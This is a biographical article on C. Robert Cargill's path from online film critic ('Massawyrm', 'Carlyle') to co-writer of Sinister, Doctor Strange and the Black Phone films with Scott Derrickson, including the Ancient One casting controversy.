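# C. Robert Cargill: from film critic to screenwriter and novelist

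## How did Cargill become a film critic?

C. Robert Cargill (born in 1975) is an American screenwriter and novelist who lives in Austin, Texas. He is best known for the films he has written with the director Scott Derrickson, including *Sinister* (2012), Marvel's *Doctor Strange* (2016) and *The Black Phone* (2021). He also writes fantasy, horror and science fiction novels. Before that, he reviewed films online for about a decade, as "Massawyrm" on one Austin website and as a cartoon character named "Carlyle" on another.

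Cargill did not plan to become a critic. He grew up in an Army family and wrote his first story at five, a *Scooby-Doo* episode that he illustrated himself. He was first published at 15, after a girl was kidnapped in San Antonio and the whole town began talking about a suspect as though he were guilty. Cargill sent an angry editorial to both local newspapers, and both ran it, he recalled in Slackerwood's *Beer and Tacos with Critic-Turned-Screenwriter C. Robert Cargill* (2011). He later studied philosophy and film in college but dropped out because he could not afford both school and food.

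In the late 1990s, Cargill was associate editor of the *Sun Poetic Times*, a San Antonio literary magazine with a circulation of 500. The staff printed it themselves and left copies at libraries and bookstores to sell for $3 each. He was also writing novels and had an agent, but no book sold. He told *The Austin Chronicle* in 2018 that at 24 he had believed his career was over.

### Massawyrm

Cargill's luck changed through the chat room of Ain't It Cool News (AICN), the film news and gossip site that Harry Knowles ran from Austin. In 2000 Knowles put on an early screening of the martial-arts film *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragon*, and a ticketing mix-up let Cargill see it twice before its release. Anghus Houvouras, who had a small site called Guerilla Film, was looking for a review. Cargill wrote one as a favor, and it drew 50,000 hits in a day. Cargill is the only source for that number,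 though he has given the same one every time he has told the story.

He stayed on at Guerilla Film and became friends with Eric Vespe, who wrote for AICN as "Quint". Vespe asked him why he wasn't writing for AICN. Cargill said he wanted to stay loyal to the people who had given him his first chance, and he gave much the same answer when Vespe asked again. When Vespe asked a third time, Cargill was no longer getting onto screening lists, and he gave in.

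The job was a column on independent films that had no distributor. AICN had recently created it, and its first writer had already left. Knowles received stacks of these films on tape and disc but had no time to watch them, so Cargill watched them and reviewed the best. His first AICN review appeared in May 2001. That summer Knowles re-injured his back and began giving Cargill tickets to ordinary releases as well. Cargill told Ars Technica in *The man who traveled through Ain’t It Cool and into Dreams And Shadows* (2013) that Knowles was a "sink or swim editor" who did not coach his writers, but added, "I have my career because of Harry."

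The column, "Indie Indie", lasted about a year and a half and required him to watch 40 to 50 hours of mostly homemade films a week. He was not paid for it, and he continued to work unpaid at AICN for five years.

Cargill has given two accounts of how he began to make a living from writing about film. In 2011 he told Slackerwood that he quit his day job first, at 30, with no paid writing lined up. His wife gave him a year, after which he would have to find a job and keep writing as a hobby. Within a few months Knowles decided to pay him, then Film.com contacted him, and by the end of the year he was earning more than he had at his day job. In 2018 he told The Austin Chronicle that the writing jobs, at Hollywood.com and Film.com, came first and allowed him to leave his job as a video store clerk.

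The 2011 version is probably more accurate. In 2018 Cargill said he worked for Hollywood.com after it bought Spill, the cartoon review site he worked on, but that purchase did not happen until 2009. By his own earlier account, AICN had been paying him since about 2006. In 2018 he was summarizing most of a decade in one spoken sentence, and he seems to have mixed up the order of events.

### Carlyle

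Spill grew out of *The Reel Deal*, a cable show that was running before Cargill had published any reviews. Korey Coleman, an Austin animator, started the show with a friend in the mid-1990s after noticing that the press got into film premieres first and for free. They gathered the addresses of distributors and promoters, signed up for a weekly slot on public-access television (free airtime for local residents), and waited for the passes. Coleman admitted that it was "pretty much a scam on my part" in *The Reel World*, a July 2000 report in The Austin Chronicle.

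By then the show had a studio audience and a readers' poll award. The hosts introduced each film, showed a clip, argued about the film and rated it. Between reviews they ran skits, including one in which Kermit the Frog solicits a prostitute. Coleman reasoned that anyone could find reviews on the web, so the hosts had to be worth watching. Cargill joined around 2002, the last of a group of five that also included Tony Guerrero, Martin Thomas and Chris Cox.

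After ten years Coleman tired of public access, ended the show, and tried remaking it as short cartoons on YouTube. MIVA, a digital advertising and marketing company, noticed the cartoons and offered to finance him. The resulting site, Spill.com, launched in May 2007. Tubefilter (2007) called it a naked attempt to reach men aged 18 to 34.

Coleman drew the animated version, but accounts differ on whose idea it was. Cargill recalled in 2018 that the two of them had come up with it together over drinks. The Austin Chronicle, reporting on the site in March 2008, credited the experiment to Coleman, who had also made the deal with MIVA himself and told the others afterwards. Both accounts could be true.

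Each Spill review began as a recorded conversation among two to four of the critics, edited down to six minutes at most. Coleman then animated it in Flash, a program for web cartoons. He pasted together short movements from a stock he had built up and matched the mouths to the words by hand. A three-and-a-half-minute segment took him four to twelve hours. The ratings ran from "Same Old Bullshit" up to "Better Than Sex".

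MIVA owned the characters' names and likenesses, so everyone except Coleman took a pseudonym. Cargill became Carlyle, the impassioned one, and Guerrero became a floating robot head called Co-Host 3000. In December 2007 the site had a million page views from 270,000 visitors. It was especially popular with 13- to 17-year-olds, though MIVA had been aiming for a somewhat different audience.

Hollywood.com bought Spill in 2009, the year Cargill left. The purchase brought raises at first, and Spill later held its own fan convention and registered more than 48,000 members. Then the new owner lost interest. Thomas told The Austin Chronicle in 2014 that there was a limit to how long a company would pay them "to tell dick jokes on the Internet" without making much money from it.

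The site closed on December 20, 2013. Coleman had already asked fans for $30,000 to start again, and Gass-Poore' (2013), in *Slackery News Tidbits*, reported that he had raised more than $75,000 in the first three days. The campaign raised more than $130,000 in total, which paid for a new site, Double Toasted. Cox started another site, OneOfUs.net.

### What he thought a critic was for

Cargill told The Austin Chronicle in 2018 that too many critics treat their taste as what they have to offer, when "everyone's taste is worthless". He said the critic's job was not to be right "but to make you think."

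Hardly anyone agreed with Cargill's reviews, though one reader who did share his taste was Derrickson. In CultureMap Austin's *From screen name to screenplay*, a December 2011 interview, Cargill said he had learned early that readers disputed his verdicts but kept reading. The compliment he heard most often was that even people he infuriated understood why he felt as he did. According to Topless Robot's *From Movie Blogger to Sinister Scribe*, he was once best known for complaining that *The Ant Bully*, a 2006 children's cartoon, was about communism.

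His method is clearest in a review from May 2006, his fifth anniversary at AICN. *Massawyrm Endures THE HORRORS OF WAR!!* reviews *Horrors of War*, a homemade-looking Second World War film with Nazi zombies and werewolves, though he could not work out why the werewolves were there. He began with the first rule he had taken from his hours of "Indie Indie", which was never to make a film more ambitious than its budget, since nobody can make *Star Wars* for $40,000. He argued that *El Mariachi* and *Primer* work because their makers knew exactly how little money they had when they wrote them. They replaced the action sequences of a bigger-budget film with story, or with ideas so complicated that the audience never notices what it isn't being shown.

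He then listed the ways *Horrors of War* breaks the rule: the battles look like men in uniform walking around a backyard, the woods look like Ohio, and the monsters get less than ten minutes of a 90-minute film. He found it heartbreaking to see how hard everyone had worked. He still recommended the film, which he had watched twice and loved, and called it an "unintentional masterpiece".

A reader could disagree with every judgment in the piece and still learn something about how cheap films succeed, which is roughly what Cargill said criticism should do. Its comic weakness is that he could not tell whether the filmmakers had meant the film to be bad. A few hours later, AICN reported in a note at the top that new context had changed his opinion and that a second review was available.

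In *Chasing C. Robert Cargill's Dreams and Shadows* (The Austin Chronicle, February 2013), Cargill said he had set out to use reviewing as a course in storytelling, and that it taught him which tropes audiences were tired of. Interviews were also training, since he could ask filmmakers whatever he wanted to know about making films.

Cargill told Topless Robot in 2015 that he loved negative reviews, and that some of the best reviews of his own work had been negative, but that he couldn't stand critics who missed something big while acting smarter than the author. His example was a young reviewer who had faulted one of his books for its lack of women in leading roles. He said she had not seen that audiences would have rejected those characters if they had been women. That claim about audiences is debatable, and it hardly proves that she misread the book. He also mentioned that she had 11 Twitter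 followers at the time, which was an odd criticism because he had started out as a stranger in a chat room himself.

### Austin and the studios

Cargill has said that being at AICN around 2001 was like being at *Rolling Stone* in the 1960s. He thinks this happened in Austin because of its distance from New York and Los Angeles, where a studio could easily get to know critics by inviting them to events, offering them interviews or bringing them to a set. The Austin critics were "ungettable". Studios also saw the internet as a cute diversion then, so they left the sites alone while the sites built huge followings. When the studios noticed, a few people went out of their way to see Knowles, and soon everybody in the business thought they had to do the same, which Cargill called "kissing the ring".

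This is surely partly true, but "ungettable" flatters the Austin critics a bit. AICN's pull depended on access to early screenings and special premieres, and Cargill had joined because he lacked that access. His other explanation is Austin itself. He told CultureMap Austin that New York belongs to actors and Los Angeles to filmmakers, while Austin is a "movie-watchers town", where he had learned more from lobby conversations and visiting directors than he could have from any book.

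In 2013 Cargill told Ars Technica that Hollywood had figured out the internet. Some sites had given up reviews to become marketing outlets, and studios gave the sites that cooperated what they wanted. He said readers had changed too. In 2001 a piece about the older films behind a new release could draw almost as much traffic as a news story, but by 2013 nobody cared about a film that had opened a few days earlier. He had long predicted that companies would buy and consolidate the sites, and colleagues nicknamed him "Cargill Little" for saying that the sky was falling.

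He also had a personal reason for stopping. He had always kept what he called a strict code about reviewing friends' films, and he knew more filmmakers the longer he worked. By November 2011, when he had sold his first script, he was finding reviews "tougher and tougher" to write without readers suspecting bias.

So Cargill had moved on before sexual assault allegations disrupted the Austin film scene he came from. In October 2016 a woman accused Devin Faraci, who edited the film site *Birth.Movies.Death.* for the Austin cinema chain Alamo Drafthouse, of groping her in a New York bar in 2004. KUT's *Sexual Assault Allegations Have Roiled Austin's Film Scene. Here's What Happened* reports that Faraci said he did not remember the incident, asked for forgiveness and resigned. In September 2017 it emerged that the Drafthouse had quietly rehired him, and he resigned again.

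Later that month Jasmine Baker alleged that Knowles had assaulted her at Drafthouse events in 1999 or 2000. Other women then accused him of harassment and assault. Knowles called Baker's allegations "100 percent untrue", according to TheWrap's *Harry Knowles to ‘Step Away’ From Ain’t It Cool News*, and handed the site to his sister. Vespe, who had brought Cargill to AICN, resigned.

Cargill knew some of the accusers, and a few were his friends. Speaking to The Austin Chronicle the following June, he sided with the women, with little hedging, although Knowles had given him his start. He compared the two men to players of musical chairs who had never expected the music to stop. He said he was sorry that their lives had gone badly, but "Maybe you shouldn't have done that to my friend."

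He still talks about other people's films on *Junkfood Cinema*, a podcast he has hosted since 2014 with Brian Salisbury, another Spill veteran. It covers old and half-forgotten movies, a subject he said websites could no longer get anyone to click on. He and the writer David Chen also give writing advice on a second podcast, *Write Along*.

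## How did a critic come to write Sinister?

Scott Derrickson, who directed the 2005 horror film *The Exorcism of Emily Rose*, had been reading AICN since film school in the 1990s. Whenever Cargill recommended a film that Derrickson had written off, Derrickson went to see it and loved it, so he started writing to thank him. Cargill thought the first letter was about *Bug*, a William Friedkin thriller that most people had disliked. He told Slackerwood in 2011 that he replied warily because people sometimes wrote to AICN pretending to be somebody else.

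Cargill and Derrickson became closer after Knowles, Cargill's editor, attacked a five-minute scene from Derrickson's next film, a 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Most of the blogs had liked the scene when it appeared online. Derrickson was heartbroken and wrote to Cargill to ask what he should do. Cargill explained that Knowles was the son of a comic-book dealer who used to leave him in the film room at conventions. Knowles had probably seen the original projected 50 times, and he was writing as a fan who thought Derrickson was getting a childhood favorite wrong. Derrickson reread the piece and agreed that it made sense. He flew Cargill out for the premiere, and they met over dinner the night before.

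The remake was a disappointment, and Derrickson didn't make another film for two years. Cargill spent those two years finishing a novel. Derrickson asked to read it, liked it, and gave him notes.

### Las Vegas

In January 2011 Cargill tweeted that he was in Las Vegas. Derrickson, who was about to arrive there to see his brother and play poker, suggested a drink. Cargill had drunk five White Russians at the Mandalay Bay casino when Derrickson asked for his professional opinion on an idea for a horror film. Two producers had promised to finance a cheap one if Derrickson brought them a good idea, and he would have final cut, meaning the last word on the finished film. Cargill gave his notes and asked if he could pitch something too. Derrickson replied that everybody got to pitch him once, Cargill told the writer Bryan Young in *C. Robert Cargill, Writer of Doctor Strange and Sinister*.

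Derrickson recalled in /Film's *Sinister At 10*, a 2022 oral history, that he immediately thought Cargill's was a "way better idea" than his own. He told Cargill to go home, write a three-to-five-page treatment (a prose summary of the story), and register it with the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. He told him the same thing the next day in the casino, and again the day after that, when he phoned Cargill's house in Austin 20 minutes after Cargill had gone to bed. Cargill decided Derrickson must be serious, slept for ten hours and wrote five pages.

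About a week and a half later, Cargill was in Los Angeles, pitching to both producers, Roy Lee and Jason Blum, in one afternoon. Blum's company, Blumhouse, had grown out of the success of *Paranormal Activity*, a very cheap "found-footage" film, meaning one that pretends to be a recording somebody has discovered. Cargill asked Blum if he knew those movies, and Blum said he made them. "Well, this is the movie about the guy who finds the footage," Cargill said, as he recalled in CinemaBlend's *Ethan Hawke’s Sinister Might Not Exist If Not For Ben Affleck And Armageddon*. Blum bought it during the meeting because he was sure someone else would think of it within six months.

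Barone (2012), in a feature for Complex, writes that the two men finished the script before they met Blum. That is probably a mistake. A few months after the sale, Cargill said they had sold a pitch, and both men have given the same account since.

Derrickson would normally have paid Cargill about $50,000 for the idea and written the script with his regular partner, but that partnership had just ended. He proposed that they write this film together, then the one he had pitched in Las Vegas, and see how it went. Two weeks in, he asked Cargill to be his permanent writing partner. They started in February and finished five weeks later, according to Slackerwood's *The 'Sinister' Side of Local Writer C. Robert Cargill*, though Cargill had earlier said it took about six.

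By August 1, 2011, Summit Entertainment had won an auction for the US rights. Deadline's *Summit Buying U.S. For Scott Derrickson-Directed Thriller With Ethan Hawke* (2011) put the cost of the film at under $5 million and reported that Summit would keep a 17.5% distribution fee and pay the filmmakers 5% of the gross. Shooting began in September on Long Island, New York. The working title was *Found Footage*, but Blum worried that people would expect a found-footage film, and Derrickson came up with *Sinister*.

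### A nightmare that was cheap to film

The idea for *Sinister* came from a dream Cargill had in 2002. He had gone home to nap after seeing *The Ring*, a horror film about a cursed videotape. In the dream, he found a projector and a box of Super 8 films, a format families once used for home movies, in his attic. He played one, and it showed a whole family being hanged from a tree.

Cargill spent years working out who would make such films and why. In the finished film, Ellison Oswalt (Ethan Hawke) is a true-crime writer who hasn't had a success since his first book. He moves his wife and two children into a house where a family was murdered so that he can write about the case, without telling them about the murders. In the attic he finds the reels, each showing the murder of a different family. The killers are the families' own missing children, under the influence of Bughuul, a deity who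 feeds on children's souls, and Ellison's daughter becomes the next of them.

Cargill first imagined Ellison as a woman. He told Topless Robot that a friend talked him out of it by arguing that audiences would forgive a father who neglected his children but would hate a mother who did. Cargill also disliked stories about writers, but he made Ellison one because he needed a reason for the character to keep the reels instead of calling the police. The only reason that worked was that Ellison could make money from them.

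By Cargill's account, Blum and Lee were looking for directors whose last film had flopped but whose names still sold films abroad. A film that cost less than its foreign sales would make a profit whether or not it was good. Cargill says he and other critics had been calling for something similar for years, but with festival directors instead of Hollywood directors who had just had a flop, and that the producers listened. He may be right, but Blum had also just seen *Paranormal Activity* make a fortune.

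*Sinister* suited this model because nearly all of it happens in one house, with one actor on screen most of the time. David Brisbin, the production designer, told /Film that the writers planned it that way so he could build a few good sets instead of many poor ones. The murder reels were meant to look like grainy home movies, so tiny crews shot all but one of them in Los Angeles before the main production. One scene came out largely out of focus, and the filmmakers kept it because it looked better. Derrickson bought the photograph that became Bughuul's face for $500 on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and kept the monster mostly out of sight. Hawke, the star, came to the film through Blum, a friend with whom he had once started a theater company.

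This is close to Cargill's old "Indie Indie" rule about matching ambition to budget. The big exception was the image from his dream. The crew brought in a real tree from Pennsylvania, in numbered pieces, and had to film it before the leaves died. On the first attempt, a stuntman slipped out of his stirrups and his harness rode up around his neck. He wasn't physically hurt, but Derrickson immediately fired the stunt coordinator and stopped production for three days. Derrickson has since said he was as much to blame, because he had allowed a stunt he hadn't seen properly tested.

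### Writing around the clock

Cargill wrote his half of the script in Austin, at night. He goes to bed around six or seven in the morning and leaves new pages for Derrickson, who lives in Los Angeles and starts work once his children are at school. Derrickson revises them and adds his own before Cargill wakes up. In 2011 they also spent about an hour a day on the phone. Cargill has said that a first draft written this way is as good as the third or fourth draft he writes alone, because someone has already pointed out his mistakes.

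Cargill and Derrickson settle disagreements by going with the best argument, and their arguments are mostly about other films. Derrickson, for instance, insisted that they could not kill children on screen. Cargill answered that they could kill families, because audiences would accept a family dying together but not a child dying alone. When they were stuck on Ellison, Cargill suggested structuring the film like *The Changeling*, a 1980 haunted-house film told entirely from one man's point of view, and they analyzed how it worked.

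In *C. Robert Cargill discusses how his former career has helped when writing a screenplay* (Pape, 2012), Cargill said he wrote for critics while Derrickson directed for a mainstream audience. Derrickson knew which moments ordinary viewers needed, and Cargill warned him when critics would "tear this film apart."

### What the critics said

*Sinister* first showed in a secret slot at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, though The Hollywood Reporter's *SXSW* (2012) revealed it the day before. The screening was due to start at 11:45 p.m. on Saturday, March 10, but earlier films ran late and the audience didn't get in until Sunday. Afterwards the director Richard Linklater hugged Cargill and said, "Welcome to the club."

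The first reviews were glowing, but many came from Cargill's friends. Slackerwood's *SXSW 2012, Day Three* (2012) noted how many of them disclosed the friendship. One friend later admitted, in /Film's *The Black Phone Writer C. Robert Cargill Has Heard All The Bad Notes*, that he had gone out of obligation, expecting to have to endure the film, and was startled by how good it was.

Critics elsewhere were more divided. On Rotten Tomatoes, 64% of 154 reviews were favorable, and Metacritic, which averages scores, gave the film 53 out of 100. Many critics praised Hawke and the home movies of the murders. Common complaints were cheap jump scares, familiar clichés and characters who behave in unrealistic ways typical of horror films. Screen Anarchy's *Fantastic Fest 2012 Review* (2012) called the home movies disturbing but said their dread did not carry over to the rest of the film.

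Opening-night audiences were lukewarm too, giving *Sinister* a C+ in CinemaScore's poll, although Derrickson had said before the release that it tested better than *Paranormal Activity*. Horror films often get low grades from CinemaScore, especially those with bleak endings like this one's.

None of this hurt the film commercially. It opened in the US on October 12, 2012, and grossed $87.7 million worldwide on a budget of about $3 million. (/Film's oral history gives $82 million, and Cargill has rounded the figure up to $90 million.) Brisbin said it gave the studio the best return, relative to cost, of anything he had worked on in decades. The film went from idea to release in 21 months, and was ready to show at SXSW after 14, which is very fast. Derrickson remembers the process taking less than a year.

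### Was it the reviewing?

Cargill told The Austin Chronicle in 2018 that writing about films had turned him into a "diagnostician", someone who can see why a story works or doesn't. He had also studied audiences. Customers at his video store told him what they loved and hated, and most critics' screenings in Austin were open to the public through radio giveaways, so he could watch the crowd and talk to people afterwards.

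The opening of *Sinister* is the best evidence for Cargill's claim. As a critic, he had seen many horror films sag in the first act because they have to introduce a family before anyone will care what happens to it. In his original pitch, he solved this by showing the hanging first, without explanation, so that the audience would sit through the domestic scenes waiting for something terrible.

His training as a critic had limits, though. In a scare involving a box, the script had only one thing crash down, and Cargill objected on set when Derrickson wanted several. Derrickson told him to trust him, and Cargill admitted he was wrong when he saw the scene with an audience. He had also helped write a scene with five children, a dog and fog, which they had to shoot outdoors on a cold night. He says nobody has ever told him it was their favorite. Critics faulted the film for clichés, although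 reviewing was supposed to have taught him, among other things, to spot tired tropes.

Cargill had more writing experience than "critic turned screenwriter" suggests. He had written a few scripts for himself, and he and some friends had tried to get a small film made in Austin. When that failed, he gave up on screenwriting and went back to novels, he told CultureMap Austin. His novel convinced Derrickson that he could write.

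Reviewing probably helped Cargill more by introducing him to Derrickson than by training him. By 2007 or 2008 he had a solid pitch that gave his friends goosebumps, but he knew nobody who could get it made. Three years later he pitched it to Derrickson, whom two producers were already competing to hire. Love Horror's *Interview with Sinister Writer C. Robert Cargill* quotes him as beginning his answer with "Luck" when asked how he had got into scriptwriting.

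### Giving up reviews

Cargill had been looking for a way out of criticism since about 2007. He made a decent living, but he worked for four outlets, sometimes 60 hours a week. He thought the work would soon dry up, because whenever one site broke a story, the others copied it, added a paragraph and published it as their own. He told Young that he foresaw "an Internet run by interns". He started his novel in 2008 as an escape, but he got out through *Sinister* first. His rule about friends' films would have made it hard to keep reviewing anyway.

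Making a film also softened him. He now thinks every great critic should work on one, even if only to carry cable. He said a critic wonders why a good character has so little screen time, while someone who has been on set knows that the actor was available for only two days and the sun was coming up.

About seven years into his film career, Cargill was pitching to a producer over sushi when the producer brought up an old, unkind review Cargill had written as Massawyrm. Cargill called what followed "the most unreal three hours of my life". At the end, the producer told him to go home and get a terrible night's sleep, because in the morning they would start fresh and make a movie together.

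## What has he written and produced since Sinister?

Cargill and Derrickson also wrote *Sinister 2* (2015), but Ciaran Foy directed it. Critics panned the film for its jump scares, clichés and gore. They had made some of the same complaints about *Sinister*, but had also found a lot to praise in it. The sequel made a little over $50 million worldwide, compared with almost $88 million for the original.

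Two more of the pair's scripts from these years never became films. They had been adapting *Deus Ex*, a cyberpunk video game series, since 2012, according to JoBlo, and gave it up to work on *Doctor Strange*. They also wrote a script for MGM based on "Demon with a Glass Hand", Harlan Ellison's episode of the 1960s science fiction series *The Outer Limits*.

### Doctor Strange

*Doctor Strange* (2016) is by far the biggest film Cargill has worked on, and he nearly missed working on it. Its hero is a sorcerer Stan Lee and Steve Ditko created for Marvel Comics in the 1960s. In the film, Stephen Strange (Benedict Cumberbatch) is an arrogant surgeon who wrecks his hands in a car crash, goes to Nepal hoping for a cure, and learns magic there instead.

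Marvel Studios hired Scott Derrickson in June 2014 to direct *Doctor Strange*. He wanted to write the script with Cargill, but Marvel thought it would miss its July 2016 release date if he both wrote and directed, and it didn't want Cargill without him. It hired Jon Spaihts, a writer of *Prometheus*, instead. Marvel then moved the release to November 2016 so that Benedict Cumberbatch could play the lead. The delay gave Derrickson time to work on the script, and he brought Cargill in.

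Cargill kept the *Doctor Strange* job quiet for most of a year. At the end of October 2015, KindanNo (2015), in *Marvel's DOCTOR STRANGE May Have A New Writer*, guessed it from his tweets, which showed that he had suddenly moved to London just before the shoot and gone to see Cumberbatch that same night. KindanNo also noted that Derrickson had kept Cargill on set every day of *Sinister* to check how the script was coming across. Cargill confirmed the news on December 14, nearly six weeks into filming, which took place mostly at a studio outside London. /Film's *'Doctor Strange' Conjures Up 'Sinister' Scribe* quoted him as writing "I'm having the best time," followed by "SQUEEEEEE!" He was evidently there for at least part of the shoot, though it is less clear what he did.

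Derrickson, Spaihts and Cargill share the writing credit. Spaihts told ScreenCrush that he was the first writer on the project and that the story began as a blank page. He worked it out with Derrickson, an executive producer, and Kevin Feige, the president of Marvel Studios. Several of the big scenes predate Cargill's involvement. To win the job, Derrickson had written a 12-page scene in which two spirits fight in a hospital while a doctor tries to save Strange's body, and Marvel bought it. He had also come up with the final battle by the time of Spaihts's early drafts. Spaihts returned near the end to finish the script and said he was delighted with Derrickson and Cargill's work.

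So Cargill's share was mostly rewriting. He and his co-writers spent about nine months on drafts, according to Looper's *The Biggest Change Kevin Feige Made To The Doctor Strange Script*. In /Film's *The One Request Kevin Feige Had For The Doctor Strange Script*, Cargill recalled that Feige had only one major request: "Can we make it weirder?"

*Doctor Strange* opened in the US on November 4, 2016, to good reviews, and received an Oscar nomination for its visual effects. It grossed $677.8 million worldwide, nearly eight times as much as *Sinister*, and cost at least $165 million, about 55 times as much.

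### The Ancient One

Cargill had got into trouble over the film months before it opened. In the comics, Strange's teacher is the Ancient One, an old Tibetan man. Marvel gave the part to Tilda Swinton, a white British actress, and when the trailer came out in April 2016, many people accused the studio of whitewashing.

That month Cargill was a guest on *Double Toasted*, the show his old Spill colleague Korey Coleman had started after the site closed. When Van Hung Tran, a viewer in the Netherlands, wrote in to ask about Swinton, Cargill called her character Marvel's "Kobayashi Maru", after a *Star Trek* training exercise that cadets cannot win. "It all comes down on which way you're willing to lose," he said, quoted in Uproxx's *‘Doctor Strange’ screenwriter says there was no way to NOT offend people* (2016).

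He then described how each choice could go wrong. The original character was a racist stereotype. If a Tibetan actor had played him, people would have objected to yet another story in which a white man goes to the East, learns its ways and becomes the hero. And if the film acknowledged that the character came from Tibet, which China rules, it would risk "alienating 1 billion people", and the Chinese government might refuse to show it.

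Some critics had suggested Michelle Yeoh, a Malaysian actress of Chinese descent, for the role. Cargill said that anyone who wanted a Chinese actress to play a Tibetan was out of their "damn fool mind", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Doctor Strange’ writer explains casting of British actress as Tibetan*. Cargill said Derrickson had decided that since they couldn't win, they might as well give a man's role to an amazing actress. He complained that everybody congratulated them for that and then scolded them because she wasn't Tibetan. He said they had known "the social justice warriors would be angry either way", according to AP's *Movie 'Doctor Strange' turns Tibetan man into European woman*.

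His remarks about China spread quickly and made things worse. Tibetans opposed to Chinese rule were especially angry, as were their supporters. Others thought the explanation made no sense. AP pointed out that Beijing objects to films that criticize its rule in Tibet, but not necessarily to those that only mention Tibet. Uproxx argued that Marvel could have avoided the problem by inventing a country for the Ancient One, as it had with Wakanda and Sokovia.

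George Takei, who played Sulu in *Star Trek*, called the explanation a "red herring", Epicstream reported. He noted that the filmmakers had already moved the action to Nepal, and argued that the Chinese government would therefore not have cared whether the character was white or Asian. He made this argument in the comments under a Facebook post in which he had written, "Marvel must think we're all idiots," according to The Independent. Takei's point is hard to answer, because fear of China could explain why the Ancient One isn't Tibetan but not why she is white.

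Marvel replied with a statement about its "very strong record of diversity". It said that "the Ancient One" is a title that passes from one person to another, and that the holder in this film is Celtic. It did not address Cargill's comments about China. TheWrap's *Marvel Responds to Tilda Swinton Casting Uproar Over ‘Doctor Strange’ Role* cites another reason from people close to the project, who said a Tibetan teacher might have reminded audiences too much of *Batman Begins*.

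Cargill soon retracted his remarks. On April 25, he tweeted that nobody at Marvel or on the film had discussed China with him. Two days later he emailed a longer apology, which appeared in The New York Times' *‘Doctor Strange’ Writer Says China-Tibet Remarks Don’t Represent Marvel* (2016). He wrote that his remarks were "personal musings", that he had joined after the first draft, and that he had taken no part in casting. He called answering the question "a moronic decision" that had embarrassed his friends.

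He had an obvious reason to write that, because Marvel employed him. On the show he had kept saying "we" and "us", and he was probably working on the script by May 2015, when Swinton was in talks for the part. But Derrickson has explained the casting without mentioning China. He had considered an Asian woman and worried that an older one would look like the "Dragon Lady" stereotype and a younger one like a fanboy's fantasy. He called his choice the lesser of two evils, "but it is still an evil". Cargill may well have been guessing about China, though it was a reasonable guess about how Hollywood worked in 2016.

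Feige changed his mind about the casting too. He said in 2021 that Marvel had thought it was being "so smart, and so cutting-edge" by avoiding the cliché of a wise old Asian man. According to TheWrap's *Kevin Feige Says Criticism of Whitewashed ‘Doctor Strange’ Casting*, the criticism was a "wake-up call", and he realized that Marvel could have cast an Asian actor without using the cliché.

### Leaving the sequel

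Derrickson was also going to direct the sequel, *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, with Cargill writing. He dropped out in January 2020, and Cargill left with him. Cargill cited "creative differences", explaining that Derrickson and Marvel wanted to make different movies, according to Winter Is Coming's *Why the original writer and director of Doctor Strange left the sequel* (2021). By then Cargill had written just a few pages about where the story might go, and only Derrickson ever saw them, according to CinemaBlend's *Doctor Strange 2*.

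Everyone involved has stuck to "creative differences" as the reason Derrickson left the *Doctor Strange* sequel, though the phrase is often a polite cover for a fight. In TheWrap's *Scott Derrickson Says He Left ‘Doctor Strange 2’*, Derrickson said he had wanted a "genuine horror film of sorts" and that he and the studio were increasingly at odds. Feige denied that horror was the problem, "Because we love that idea," in an interview quoted in 92.9 NIN's *Kevin Feige Reveals Why Scott Derrickson Left ‘Doctor Strange’ Sequel*. These accounts don't quite conflict, because Derrickson never said that Marvel had turned down a horror film. He said they disagreed about which movie to make and how to make it, and nobody has been more specific.

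Sam Raimi directed the sequel instead, from a script by Michael Waldron, and it grossed $955.8 million. Derrickson went to the premiere.

Derrickson and Cargill also wanted to make *The Black Phone*, a script they had finished and were about to offer to other directors. Then, as Cargill recalled in Dread Central's *Why Director Scott Derrickson Bailed on DOCTOR STRANGE 2*, Derrickson phoned him and said, "Dude, I have to make this movie."

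### The Black Phone

The script comes from a 2004 short story by Joe Hill, the son of Stephen King. In the story, a killer locks a boy named Finney in a basement with a disconnected telephone that rings. Derrickson had read it soon after Hill published it in the collection *20th Century Ghosts* and wanted to film it faithfully. But the story was too short for a feature, and for years he couldn't think of what to add.

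Derrickson eventually added his own childhood. He grew up in a working-class neighborhood of Denver where, he said, all the parents whipped their children, and the children fought at school and on the way there and back. One child's mother had been murdered, and her killer had wrapped her body in phone wire and left it in a lake. Derrickson had been going over his childhood in therapy when he brought up the idea of a horror film partly about his own life.

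He and Cargill set the film in North Denver in 1978. They gave Finney bullies, a friend who fights them off, and an alcoholic father who beats Finney's sister, Gwen. She has inherited her dead mother's psychic dreams, and much of the film follows her attempts to use them to find her brother.

They also expanded the phone calls. In Hill's story only one dead boy gets through to Finney, while in the film five do, all earlier victims of the killer, known as the Grabber. Most of them suggest a way to escape, and every attempt fails. One has Finney dig a tunnel, but the foundations of the house go too deep. At the end, he uses what is left from these attempts to catch the Grabber, who falls into the hole. The attempts keep the plot moving even though it stays in one room for most of the film.

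Cargill produced the film with Derrickson and Jason Blum. It cost $16 million to $18 million, several times as much as *Sinister* but about a tenth of the lowest estimate for *Doctor Strange*. The crew reused many methods from *Sinister*. Most of the action takes place on a few sets, and the dreams were shot on Super 8, the format of the murder reels. Ethan Hawke also returned, playing the Grabber. He had avoided villains because he was afraid of being typecast, but he liked the story and the idea of playing a man who hides behind a mask.

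*The Black Phone* premiered in September 2021 at Fantastic Fest, a genre film festival in Austin, and reached US theaters on June 24, 2022, after several delays. It grossed $161.4 million. Most reviews were positive, especially about the acting, though critics disagreed about the premise. The film won four Chainsaw Awards from the horror magazine *Fangoria*, including best wide release.

### Black Phone 2

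Finney kills the Grabber at the end of the first film, which posed a problem for a sequel. Hill suggested an idea to Derrickson, who was willing to make it if the first film did well. In *Black Phone 2* (2025), which Cargill again co-wrote and produced, the dead Grabber phones Finney and claims to have escaped from Hell. In 1982, Gwen dreams about murders at a winter camp in 1957. She and Finney go there and are trapped by a blizzard, and the Grabber attacks her in her sleep, leaving real wounds.

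Universal moved the release from June to October 17, 2025. The film opened at the top of the US box office with $27.3 million and finished with $132.7 million worldwide, including $77.4 million from the US and Canada. It made less than the first film on a budget nearly twice as large, $30 million, but still grossed more than four times that budget.

On Rotten Tomatoes, 72% of 196 reviews of *Black Phone 2* were favorable, and Metacritic gave it 61 out of 100, both somewhat better than *Sinister*'s scores. Opening-night audiences gave it a B, down from a B+ for *The Black Phone*. Derrickson and Cargill have both said they will make a third film only if they find a story that is worth it.

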